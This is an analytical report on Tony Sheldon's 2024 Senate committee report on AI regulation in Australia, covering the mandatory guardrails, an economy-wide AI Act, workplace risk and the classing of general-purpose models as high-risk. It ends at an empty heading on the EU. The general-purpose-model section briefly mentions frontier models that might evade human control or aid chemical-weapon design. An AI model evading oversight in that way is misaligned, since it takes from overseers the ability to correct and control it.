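# Tony Sheldon's 2024 Senate report on AI and its call for an economy-wide law that treats general-purpose models as high-risk

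## The Senate inquiry and the government proposal it answered, 2023 to September 2024

In November 2024 a committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, recommended that the government pass a single Act to regulate high-risk uses of artificial intelligence in every sector of the economy. The committee wanted the Act to treat general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, as high-risk. Its recommendations remain under discussion because the government has since promised narrower binding rules. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November 2026 that companies building the most advanced models would face mandatory safeguards and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

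### The committee and its chair

Tony Sheldon, the committee's chair, is a Labor senator for New South Wales. According to his Parliament of Australia biography, *Senator Tony Sheldon*, he was national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union from 2006 to 2019, entered the Senate in 2019 and chaired its inquiry into job security from December 2020 to March 2022. *About Tony*, on his own website, repeats his promise to serve "as a trade unionist first, and a parliamentarian second". His interest in AI goes back to his union years. In iTnews' *Transport union demands AI speed bump*, he warned of lost jobs and of crashes in which a machine chooses who dies, and complained that economics, not voters or the community, was driving the adoption of AI.

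The Senate sets up a select committee to examine one matter. According to the Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees*, such a committee can compel witnesses to attend and organisations to hand over documents. It can advise the government, but it cannot make law or oblige a minister to act. Stephanie Gill (2023), writing on the parliament's website, found that successive governments had regularly missed the three-month deadline for answering Senate committee reports, with no apparent consequence. Sheldon, the committee's chair, belonged to the governing Labor Party, so he could try to persuade ministers in his own party, but his report did not bind them.

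Labor held only two of the committee's six seats and did not control it. One seat was Sheldon's, and the other passed from Fatima Payman to Lisa Darmanin in mid-2024. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* lists the other four senators as David Shoebridge of the Greens, who was deputy chair, the independent David Pocock, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition, the alliance of Liberal and National parties then in opposition.

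The Senate created the committee on 26 March 2024 and gave it a wide brief, which the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background* sets out. The committee was to look at:

- recent trends in AI, especially generative AI, which produces text, images and other content
- risks such as bias, discrimination and error
- other countries' approaches to reducing those risks
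- uses of AI that could benefit citizens, the environment or the economy
- ways to foster a responsible Australian AI industry
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions
- the environmental impact of the technology.

The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024. Five took place before September, when the government published the proposal that the committee later answered. The Senate moved the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that it could consider any effects of generative AI on the United States election. In October 2024 the committee published an interim report with five recommendations on AI in elections and politics.

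### How the government came to propose binding duties

Before the inquiry, in June 2023, the government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI and asked where existing law and governance fell short. The consultation drew 510 submissions, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the committee's final report. Australia then had no general AI statute. Businesses were subject to ordinary law on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, and had eight voluntary ethics principles that the industry department had released in 2019.

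In its interim response of January 2024, the government concluded that this body of law did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, particularly in high-risk applications and in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It found that existing laws did too little to prevent harm. It also found that the speed and scale of AI could make harm worse, and sometimes irreversible, so a response specific to AI might be necessary. But the government held that many applications needed no new regulation and that low-risk uses should proceed largely unimpeded. It promised to consider mandatory duties for high-risk AI but did not yet promise to enact them.

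A temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology then advised on how to define high risk, possible duties and ways to put them into law. Its term ended on 30 June 2024. In September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which sought public comment on ten "mandatory guardrails". These would be legal duties of testing, transparency and accountability for those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. The department also released the first version of a Voluntary AI Safety Standard so that businesses could adopt similar practices while ministers decided about the law.

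The proposals paper was more specific than the interim response about the weaknesses of existing law. Many statutes rest on the assumption that a human acts and decides. Most impose duties on the business that uses an AI product, and few apply to the company that trained the model inside it. A person who suffers harm may have legal rights but be unable to prove what the software did.

### Who would owe the duties, and at what point

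The proposal relies heavily on two pairs of definitions. An AI model is the trained engine, and an AI system is the product built around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. The distinction matters legally because one model can be used in many systems, which different companies sell for different purposes.

A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside its own organisation. If an employer buys software to sort job applications, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The guardrails would put no duties on the applicant, whom the department counted as an end user.

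The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best control the risk. A developer knows what data went into a model and can change the model, while a deployer knows the setting in which it will be used. But the two roles can overlap. A deployer that uses a model through a remote connection has little power to alter it, whereas one that downloads an openly released model can rework it substantially. The department left open for comment how much reworking should turn a deployer into a developer.

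The department favoured duties that apply before harm occurs (ex ante) over reliance on remedies afterwards (ex post). For example, the law would require developers and employers to test hiring software for bias before it screened anyone, rather than rely on rejected applicants to complain of discrimination afterwards. Australia already regulates medicines and medical devices in this way. The department argued that AI suited the same treatment because its harms can spread quickly, affect whole groups and be hard to foresee, while litigation is slow and costly.

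The evidence for that argument was uneven. The department could point to actual cases of bias. Amazon had abandoned a recruitment tool that favoured men, and a facial recognition system in a 2019 study had falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. The department acknowledged that there was limited research on the gravest possibility, that people might lose control of highly autonomous AI, and that its severity and likelihood were unclear. It relied on precaution for that risk, as regulators do with chemicals and food safety.

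### Deciding which uses are high-risk

The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, so the definition of that term would settle how far the law reached. Where the uses of a system are known or foreseeable, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that organisations assess them against six principles. The first five name kinds of harm:

- (a) harm to an individual's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations
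- (b) harm to an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on an individual
- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

Principle (f) is the severity and extent of those harms. Here an organisation would consider who is likely to suffer, how many people, how badly and how probably, and whether its precautions work. (General-purpose models, whose uses nobody can fully foresee, formed a separate category, with its own questions about thresholds.)

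Two workplace examples show how the principles would apply. An automated service that scans CVs and decides whether a person is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can deny someone work and discriminate against certain groups. These risks engage at least principles (a) and (d), and their consequences are serious enough to satisfy (f). An AI system that pre-fills payroll information from existing time and attendance data also handles personal information, but it is unlikely to be high-risk because it copies facts the employer already holds rather than making a judgement on which a person's livelihood may depend.

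This is the main attraction of principles over a fixed list of high-risk uses. Unless the drafters wrote an exception, a list that simply named employment would cover the payroll tool as well as the CV scanner. Principles can also cover uses that nobody foresaw when the law passed.

However, the principles make it less certain which systems count as high-risk. The department's own intermediate example was a rostering system, which it said could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Two employers could reasonably disagree about how likely that was. The principles contain no score or cut-off, and each organisation would initially judge its own system. The department recognised this problem and asked whether a list of illustrative uses should supplement or replace the principles.

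### The ten guardrails

Once a system counted as high-risk, its developers and deployers would have ten duties, divided between them according to their roles.

1. Accountability: set up and publish a process that shows who is responsible for what, how staff are trained and how the organisation will comply with the law.
2. Risk management: identify the known and foreseeable risks to people, groups and society before the system is in use, then remove or reduce them. Some risks may be severe enough that the organisation should reconsider deployment altogether.
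3. Data governance and security: obtain data legally, disclose its sources, check that it is representative and fit for purpose, and protect both data and system from intrusion.
4. Testing and monitoring: test the model against measurable standards before the system goes on the market, and keep watching its performance afterwards.
5. Human oversight: make sure that qualified people can understand the system and intervene. Where supervision in real time is impractical, a person must be able to review and reverse its decisions.
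6. Information for end users: tell people when AI makes or informs a decision relevant to them and when they are dealing with AI directly, and use best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Challenge: give people whom the system has harmed a way to complain and to contest its decisions.
8. Transparency along the supply chain: developers explain a system's data, capabilities and limits to deployers, and deployers report serious incidents and failures back to developers.
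9. Records: keep technical documentation over the system's life and give it to authorities on request. Organisations that train the most advanced general-purpose models, where these may have dangerous capabilities, would also have to disclose those training runs to the government.
10. Conformity assessment: check compliance with the other guardrails before the system goes on the market, obtain certification, and repeat the check periodically and after any significant change.

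For the CV scanner, the developer would examine its training data and test whether it marked down women or ethnic minorities. The employer would tell applicants that software was assessing them, have a qualified person who could overrule it, and give rejected applicants a way to object. These duties depend on one another because an applicant cannot contest a decision without knowing that software made it, and an outside assessor cannot check a test that left no record.

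The scheme's strictness would depend largely on who carried out the assessment under the tenth guardrail, which the department had not decided. It could be a regulator, an independent assessor or the developer itself. Self-assessment would be cheaper and quicker to introduce, since Australia might not have enough qualified assessors, but the company that wanted to sell a product would be the first to judge its safety. The department was also worried about the burden on small businesses and suggested they might keep less detailed records.

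### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The same ten duties could enter Australian law by different routes, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described three.

Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, the government would write the guardrails into existing laws one by one and leave enforcement to existing regulators. Businesses already knew those laws, a company in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define AI differently, and some might lack the money, expertise or will to act. A company working across several sectors could face different rules in each. The process might also take longer than passing one Act. The most serious drawback was that pre-release duties could be added only to regimes that already allowed for them, such as the law on therapeutic goods. Because the guardrails were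 meant to be preventive, the department accepted that Option 1 might need parts of the other two options.

Option 2, the framework approach, would begin with a new Act containing common definitions, a common threshold for high risk and the guardrails. These would take effect only once Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing powers and penalties. Laws would use one consistent set of terms, which Parliament could update in one place, and companies would have less room to exploit differences between laws. But the framework would apply only through the laws that adopted it, so developers could still fall outside it, and several agencies would have to agree to reform their laws at about the same time.

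Option 3, whole-of-economy legislation, would create an AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The Act could bind developers directly and apply the same definitions and enforcement in every sector. The regulator could build expertise and share it with others. The department listed three drawbacks: duplication of existing laws, coordination problems between regulators, and the time and resources needed to find or establish the right regulator. To limit duplication, it suggested that a sector's own law should prevail where that law met or exceeded the Act's standard. Software in medical devices, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates, might fall outside the Act entirely, as it would under the Canadian bill that served as a model.

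The department did not name a preference, but its analysis leaned towards Option 3, which the committee later chose. It thought good drafting could reduce two of that option's three drawbacks, whereas the first two options would by design miss many developers. Much therefore depended on the exemptions for sectors with adequate laws of their own, and the work of mapping where those laws were sufficient had not yet been done.

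## The November 2024 report and its case for a single AI Act

The committee tabled its final report on Tuesday 26 November 2024, the Senate's deadline. Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) gave the date as 27 November, but the Senate's list of tabled reports, in Parliament of Australia's *Committee-related activity in the chamber*, gives the 26th. The ACTU, the national union federation, also welcomed "today's report" on the 26th in *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024).

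The table condenses the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). The right-hand column gives the responses of the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, from their *Dissenting report*. Robodebt, mentioned under recommendation 12, was a government scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

| Subject | What the committee asked the government to do | Coalition senators |
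|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 1. Pass a dedicated Act for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy (Option 3) | Only as a last resort |
| Regulation | 2. Define high-risk uses by principles, with a non-exhaustive list of named uses | List redundant if the principles are robust |
| Regulation | 3. Put general-purpose models, such as large language models, on that list | Same objection to a list |
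| Australian capability | 4. Increase support for Australian AI capability, with a focus on existing strengths and First Nations perspectives | Agreed that capability is important |
| Work | 5. Make sure the definition of high risk clearly includes AI that affects people's rights at work | Opposed |
| Work | 6. Extend work health and safety law to the workplace risks of AI | Supported, for legitimate health and safety risks |
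| Work | 7. Consult workers, employers and their organisations thoroughly on further regulation | Supported, but with no duty on businesses to consult |
| Copyright | 8. Keep consulting creative workers and rightsholders about technology companies' use of their work | Opposed breaches of the Copyright Act |
| Copyright | 9. Require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training, and to license and pay for them | Called on developers to be open about such use |
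| Copyright | 10. Urgently consult on how to pay creators for commercial AI output based on their work | Supported |
| Automated decisions | 11. Carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals, including a right to meaningful information about substantially automated decisions | No position until consultation ended |
| Automated decisions | 12. Create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, and a body to monitor them, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended | Noted that consultation was continuing |
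| Infrastructure | 13. Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure so that it is sustainable and in the national interest | Supported |

Most of these recommendations ask the government to consult, to continue existing work or to carry out advice it already had. The committee was cautious even on Australian capability and did not endorse calls for direct government involvement in an Australian general-purpose model, as Brookes noted in *Senate calls for sweeping AI Act after clash with tech giants*. Recommendation 1 would change the law the most.

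### Why the committee chose one Act

Witnesses broadly agreed that the law should concentrate on high-risk AI and leave low-risk uses largely alone, but they disagreed about its form. In its chapter on regulation, the committee rejected Option 1, under which the government would write the guardrails into existing laws one by one. It considered the threats from AI too broad and too large for that approach. It also expected each sector to end up with its own rules, which would worsen the gaps and inconsistencies in existing law.

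The committee saw more merit in Option 2, a framework Act that takes effect as other laws adopt it. It said some laws would need amendment in any case, such as those on industrial relations, work health and safety, and elections. It worried that Parliament would reform some areas first, and that rights in the areas left until later might "fall through the cracks". Because the technology changes quickly, Parliament might also have to keep amending many separate statutes.

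The committee argued that a standalone Act would avoid both problems and still allow targeted amendments to other laws. It conceded that such an Act could duplicate existing rules and said the government should try to minimise this, but did not explain how. It judged that three benefits outweighed this risk: coordination and coverage across the economy, regulatory efficiency, and consistency with other countries' approaches.

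This reasoning works better against Option 1 than against Option 2, which would also let Parliament update the definitions and guardrails in one place. Options 2 and 3 differ mainly in coverage. If Parliament had adopted the framework in employment law but not yet in insurance law, Option 2 would apply the guardrails to software that screens job applicants but not to software that decides who can buy insurance. Option 3 would cover both from the start.

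How much that matters depends on how many harmful uses existing law misses. The committee relied on the weaknesses the Industry Department had identified. It did not go through the statutes to see which gaps an amendment could close.

### The case for relying on existing law

Several organisations wanted that work done first. SBS, a public broadcaster, told the inquiry that Australia did not necessarily need standalone legislation, because it already had relevant regulation and a new Act could add unnecessary layers. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape in industries that already had their own rules. The Governance Institute of Australia asked the government to review how well existing laws dealt with AI, pointing to the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law. DIGI, an association of digital companies, wanted the government to consider clarifying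 and strengthening existing law before it passed any AI-specific law.

The committee attributed such arguments "particularly" to the large technology companies that develop general-purpose models, but this understates the opposition. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that discrimination law already applies to new technology. She wanted the government to use and adapt existing laws where it could, then regulate whatever new problems remained. Her approach allows for an AI Act, but only after the government has looked for gaps in existing law.

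McGrath and Reynolds took much the same view. They did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but they would use one only to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that an Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" at a time when Australian productivity was hardly growing. They did not estimate the loss, but they cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy, figures that Cyber Daily traced to a Microsoft executive's evidence. Those forecasts cover AI as a whole, so they are little help in estimating how much of that value Australia would lose through a law confined to high-risk uses.

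The two sides were closer than their labels suggest. Sheldon also wanted existing laws amended "as necessary", in a post reproduced in Startup Daily's *Australian politicians want OpenAI and other artificial intelligence platforms like Meta’s Llama*. The Coalition's own test might well lead to an Act. The department had pointed out that model developers had few duties, which is plausibly a gap that amendments cannot fill. However, an Act designed only to fill such gaps would be narrower than Option 3.

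The committee and the Coalition senators disagreed mostly about what to do first. The committee wanted to legislate across the economy and then deal with overlaps, while the senators wanted to amend existing laws and then see what gaps remained. The senators' approach would impose fewer unnecessary duties, but the department had warned that it could be slow. That risk of delay is in some tension with the senators' other complaint, that the government's "complete inaction" on AI was a disgrace.

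### What became of the foreign laws

The committee supported its choice by citing the approaches "or intended approaches" of the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, including Colorado. The word "intended" mattered because only the EU had a comprehensive AI Act in force in November 2024.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required "high-impact" systems to meet safety and human rights standards. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, six weeks after the committee reported, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). At the end of 2025, Mondaq's *Year in Review 2025 Canadian Digital Policy* predicted that AI regulation would proceed separately from privacy reform. In 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which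 would require AI chatbot services to act responsibly, according to the AI Governance Tracker. It is narrower than the earlier proposal, which would have covered high-impact systems generally.

The British example was weaker from the start. The Starmer government said in July 2024 that it intended to introduce an AI bill, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. In 2024 Britain relied on existing regulators, with some central coordination, and on voluntary measures by developers, an approach closer to the option the committee rejected.

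In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on guidelines and standards rather than an enforcement scheme like the EU's, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Colorado came much closer to the report's proposal. In May 2024 it passed a law on high-risk AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. They could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

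On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect. The replacement removes developers' and deployers' duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It also drops the "high-risk" category and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The remaining provisions mainly cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

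Colorado kept requirements similar to the Australian guardrails on informing people and keeping records, but dropped much of the preventive work on risk. The US privacy organisation EPIC objected to that loss in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The committee could not have foreseen all of this, though the Canadian bill had already spent more than two years in parliament and Polis's doubts were public. The committee's argument from foreign practice is now much weaker, and consistency with other countries may even count against a broad Act. The Australian Institute of Company Directors had reminded the inquiry that the Productivity Commission advised Australia to avoid AI rules stricter than those overseas. The argument that an Act would cover gaps in Australian law is unaffected, because those gaps exist regardless of foreign law.

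### Defining high risk

An Act limited to high-risk uses needs a definition of high risk that businesses can apply. The committee recommended basing it on general principles of harm, supplemented by a list of named uses. It thought a list alone might be too prescriptive and would miss unanticipated uses, and that principles alone could leave businesses uncertain. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, had both supported this combination.

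Under the committee's approach, a company would know that the law applied if its product appeared on the list. Because the list would be non-exhaustive, companies would still have to assess unlisted products against the principles. McGrath and Reynolds objected that sufficiently robust principles would cover every high-risk use, making a list redundant. Such principles would cover those uses, but the list is meant to provide certainty, because an employer that buys CV-scanning software should not need a legal opinion on whether it threatens human rights.

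The Coalition senators were right, however, that the committee had not explored the idea in much detail. It gave the definition one paragraph and did not explain whether a company could avoid the duties by showing that its version of a listed use was harmless. That question matters more for broad entries on the list, such as the general-purpose models in recommendation 3.

### Why work received special treatment

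Recommendation 5 would broaden the definition of high-risk AI for workplaces. In Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the committee accepted that the department's principles would already catch many harmful uses, including biased recruitment and surveillance that damages workers' mental health. But it disagreed with the department's view that a tool for pre-filling payroll information was unlikely to be high-risk, because a mistake in someone's pay could seriously infringe their rights and threaten their economic security.

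The committee concluded from this example that it was risky to "pick and choose" which workplace uses should carry duties of consultation, transparency and accountability. Employers have more bargaining power than employees, who often know little about how AI affects their working lives. The committee therefore wanted the definition, whatever its form, to include any use of AI that may affect people's rights at work.

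Recommendation 5 would make the likelihood and scale of a payroll error much less important. If the tool could affect someone's entitlements, the employer and the developer would owe the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment. The committee had reason to worry about simple software, since Robodebt did great damage with basic calculations. But the department's principle on severity and extent could already account for a payroll system serving thousands of people. The committee did not explain why a small firm's timesheet tool needed the same treatment, and it set no lower limit.

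McGrath and Reynolds opposed the recommendation as a blanket restriction that would add red tape and dilute the rules for AI that was actually high-risk. They partly misdescribed it, because they objected to treating all uses of AI by people at work as high-risk, whereas the recommendation concerns AI that affects workers' rights. It would not apply to an accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. Their objection is stronger for the payroll example, which could bring in a lot of routine office software.

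In addition to the definition, Recommendation 6 would apply work health and safety law to AI. That law requires employers to identify and minimise risks and consult their workers, and it lets workers stop work when they face a serious and imminent danger. Unions and some Australian AI companies supported this. Michael Gately, the chief executive of Trellis Data, thought the law should treat AI like a manufactured product whose maker must fix defects and pay for the harm they cause.

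The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, also supported recommendation 6, but they had a narrower idea of workplace risk. The Victorian Trades Hall Council had told the committee that surveillance causes stress and burnout, and that Amazon warehouse workers often receive warnings for taking too long in the bathroom. The senators thought several submissions exaggerated the dangers, and they rejected one that called keystroke and email monitoring "dehumanising". A future government could therefore adopt the recommendation without restricting much of the surveillance that unions complained about.

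### What the Greens and David Pocock added

The Australian Greens thought the report's focus on high-risk AI was too narrow, because mainstream uses also carry some risk. David Shoebridge, the committee's deputy chair, was disappointed that it contained no overarching strategy and proposed consultation on a national one. The Greens made three further recommendations:

- guidance to stop companies from using old contracts, many of them signed before generative AI existed, to claim a performer's voice or likeness for AI
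- a rule that government may automate decisions without human intervention only where this would leave the people concerned better off
- a plan for the environmental effects of AI, including new building standards for data centres and reporting on their energy and water use.

In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator Pocock (2024) supported all 13 recommendations but wanted some to "go further, faster". He asked the government to prioritise a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. Greg Sadler of the Good Ancestors Project had told the inquiry that the National AI Centre promoted adoption, which competed with safety, and that Australia needed a separate institute to study the risks of frontier models. Pocock also wanted a ban on AI in electoral material before the next election, and a bill to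 clarify how copyright law applies to generative AI.

Pocock wrote in the final sitting week of 2024, with an election due within months. The government did not table its response to the committee until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

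## Why the report classed general-purpose models as high-risk, and how the EU approach differs

Recommendation 3 would affect the largest AI companies most directly. In the report's chapter on regulation, the committee asked the government to ensure that its list of high-risk uses "explicitly includes general-purpose AI models, such as large language models". A large language model learns to predict and produce language by training on enormous amounts of text.

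The recommendation names no product, so journalists supplied examples. Dudley-Nicholson's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’* mentioned OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* also gave ChatGPT as an example. Strictly, ChatGPT is a system, whereas the committee referred to models. Muscat's *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (2024) reports that Sheldon named GPT, Llama and Gemini and said that such models "must be treated as high-risk by default".

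### What the companies told the committee

When the committee asked Amazon, Google and Meta how they collected the training data for their models, all three said they used publicly available information. They pointed to robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask automated programs not to copy its pages, so it is up to the owner to opt out.

The senators also wanted to know about the data these companies hold on users of their other services, which the committee thought gave them an advantage in building language models. The answers, as the Parliament of Australia recorded them, were patchy:

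- Amazon confirmed that it used a "limited number" of voice recordings from Alexa devices in people's homes. It would not say whether it had trained its models on material from Prime Video, Kindle or Audible.
- Google said that by default it did not train on the data of Cloud and Workspace customers without their permission. When the committee sent a list of 28 Google products and asked which had supplied user data, the company repeated that it trained only on publicly available data.
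- Meta confirmed that it had used Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 if their privacy setting was "public". It said it excluded accounts held by people under 18, but did not say whether it excluded photos of children that adults had posted. It also did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp.

Sheldon's public claims sometimes went further than this evidence. Muscat reported the complaint that Meta had scraped the profiles of every Australian user since 2007, but Meta had admitted only to using public posts.

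On copyright, Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services argued that Australia's stricter law could discourage companies from training AI on material that represented Australian culture. According to the report's chapter on industry and workers, the committee asked whether Amazon would pay Australian creators for work it had taken without authorisation, and Amazon declined to respond. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds also criticised the three companies, writing that they had variously not responded, said they could not develop language models without copyrighted works, or said they had used too much data to know what was in it.

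The committee also had evidence from outside the hearings in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates models on 100 indicators of openness. In May 2024 the index gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41, and found that companies were most secretive about data. These findings gave the committee good grounds for saying that outsiders could not find out what had gone into the models, but they are weaker evidence about how much harm the models could do.

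### Which reasons concern risk

The committee gave seven reasons for recommendation 3. Two concern the models: the breadth and scale of their possible applications, and the lack of transparency around them. The other five mainly concern the companies:

- their market power
- their record of avoiding accountability and regulation
- what the committee called "overt and explicit theft" of copyrighted material
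- their collection of personal information without consent
- their avoidance of the committee's questions.

Most of the committee's complaints about the conduct of Amazon, Google and Meta support enforcing or changing copyright, privacy and competition law, rather than classing a model as high-risk. If the companies had answered every question and paid for every book, most of these complaints would disappear, but people could still use the same models to screen job applicants or write convincing scams. A company could also infringe copyright to train low-risk software, such as a program that only identifies birds.

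There are two partial exceptions. Collecting personal information can make the model itself riskier because, as McGrath and Reynolds pointed out, private details could appear in its later outputs. A company's record of avoiding regulation is relevant to whether a regulator should let the company assess its own compliance, although the record does not show that its models are dangerous.

The high-risk label would also have helped reduce secrecy, since the guardrail on data would require developers to disclose their data sources. But recommendation 9 already asked all developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works, whatever the risk of their products.

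The models' wide use is a much better reason to class them as high-risk. If many products rely on one model, a flaw in it can affect all of them, and the businesses that sell those products may be unable to find or fix it, especially if the developer keeps details of the model secret.

Earlier in the same chapter, the committee raised another argument, which it did not repeat when explaining recommendation 3. It described frontier models that might help someone design chemical weapons or exploit flaws in safety-critical software, or that might evade human control. It also noted that Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. These risks are probably the strongest reason to regulate models before anyone has chosen a use for them. However, they apply only to the most capable models, so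 they support a narrower rule than the committee recommended.

### Whether developers can afford it

The committee said some of the large companies had opposed the high-risk label in their submissions on the proposals paper, partly because compliance would be burdensome. It replied that firms with the resources to develop these models also had the resources to comply.

That is convincing for Google, but recommendation 3 has no minimum size. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) opposed classing all general-purpose AI as high-risk and gave customer service chatbots and small language models as examples of potentially low-risk uses. The association represents multinational technology companies as well as start-ups, so it had an interest in lighter rules, but its point about small models is fair.

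The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted anyone who adapts a model as a developer. An Australian start-up that retrained Llama on legal documents might therefore have a developer's duties with far less money than Meta. In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the government to give more support to Australian AI, presumably including such firms. The committee could have suggested lighter duties for them, but it did not address small developers in its reply about resources.

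### A model on a list of uses

Recommendation 3 also has a drafting problem, because it would put general-purpose models on a list of high-risk uses. A model such as GPT-4 has many uses, including ranking CVs, translating a newsletter and looking for flaws in a bank's software. If the law lists the model itself, it is unclear who owes the duties and for which activities.

In its response to the proposals paper, the University of Sydney asked whether the government meant to cover every AI system that used a general-purpose model or only the models themselves. The university already ran several chatbots and agents on such models, and it did not think they were risky enough to need legislation.

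If the recommendation is read broadly, a business that translated its newsletter with ChatGPT would be deploying high-risk AI and could need a conformity assessment. If it is read narrowly, only the model's developer would have obligations, unless the business used the model for something that was itself high-risk. The narrow reading fits the committee's explanation better, because the committee said that "these developers" would face higher requirements and that low-risk uses should proceed without undue burden. The recommendation leaves the question open, so the government would have to settle it in the Act.

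Even then, some of the guardrails would not suit a model. One would let people challenge decisions that harmed them. A rejected job applicant can challenge the recruiter, but the developer of the model the recruiter used made no decision about the applicant and may not know the recruiter exists. *Mandatory Guardrails*, an account of one submission to the consultation, argued that a single set of guardrails for all models and systems would probably regulate too much, too little or both. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that the guardrails needed tailoring and asked how to adapt them for different general-purpose models.

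### All models or only the largest

In January 2024, the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* recognised the need to consider specific obligations for frontier or general-purpose models. The proposals paper then gave such models their own category of high-risk AI.

The paper was inconsistent about how many models belonged in this category. It first described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models whose applications and risks nobody could fully foresee, but later said that the government proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. It then asked whether this was right, or whether the government should instead identify high-risk models by the principles, by expert advice or by a training-compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs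 during training). The committee chose the broadest option, covering all general-purpose models, and did not discuss a threshold.

If all general-purpose models are treated as high-risk, the definition of "general-purpose" matters. The department defined a general-purpose model as one that people could use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* showed that this might include even a simple statistical model that classifies flowers, because redesigning it to classify trees could be called adaptation. The employers' association Ai Group (2024) understood why the department had included general-purpose models, given their potential for unforeseen risks, but asked for clearer indicators of which ones were high-risk.

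A compute threshold would exclude the flower classifier. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before they start, whereas they may not know what the model can do until afterwards. The Australian Information Industry Association objected that computing power is not the same as risk and that a threshold may soon be obsolete. The objection has some merit, because better training methods can produce equally capable models with less compute. That is a good reason to revise the threshold and use other tests alongside it, but it does not support covering every model, which the association also opposed.

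McGrath and Reynolds repeated their objection that robust principles make a list redundant. Swinburne University of Technology also thought that principles would better cover the risks of general-purpose AI. But the department had proposed its principles for intended and foreseeable uses, and the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide on data and testing before most of its customers have thought of a use. The department warned that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

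This is a good answer to the Coalition senators under the principles in the proposals paper. But Parliament could write another principle that covered highly capable models whatever their intended use. Recommendation 3 would then be redundant, as the senators said, although the developers of those models would have much the same duties.

The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued that rules based on hypothetical harms would probably be ineffective or too restrictive. It preferred to deal with real risks as they emerged. It also wanted regulators to compare AI with the realistic alternative rather than with a world without risk. For example, CV-ranking software would be compared with human recruiters, who have biases of their own.

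Waiting makes sense where a regulator can notice the harm and someone can put it right, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected applicant. Waiting is much harder to justify when a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, because a single failure could kill many people. The commission's submission is therefore more persuasive as an argument against covering all general-purpose models than against special duties for the most capable ones.

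### How the EU separates uses from models

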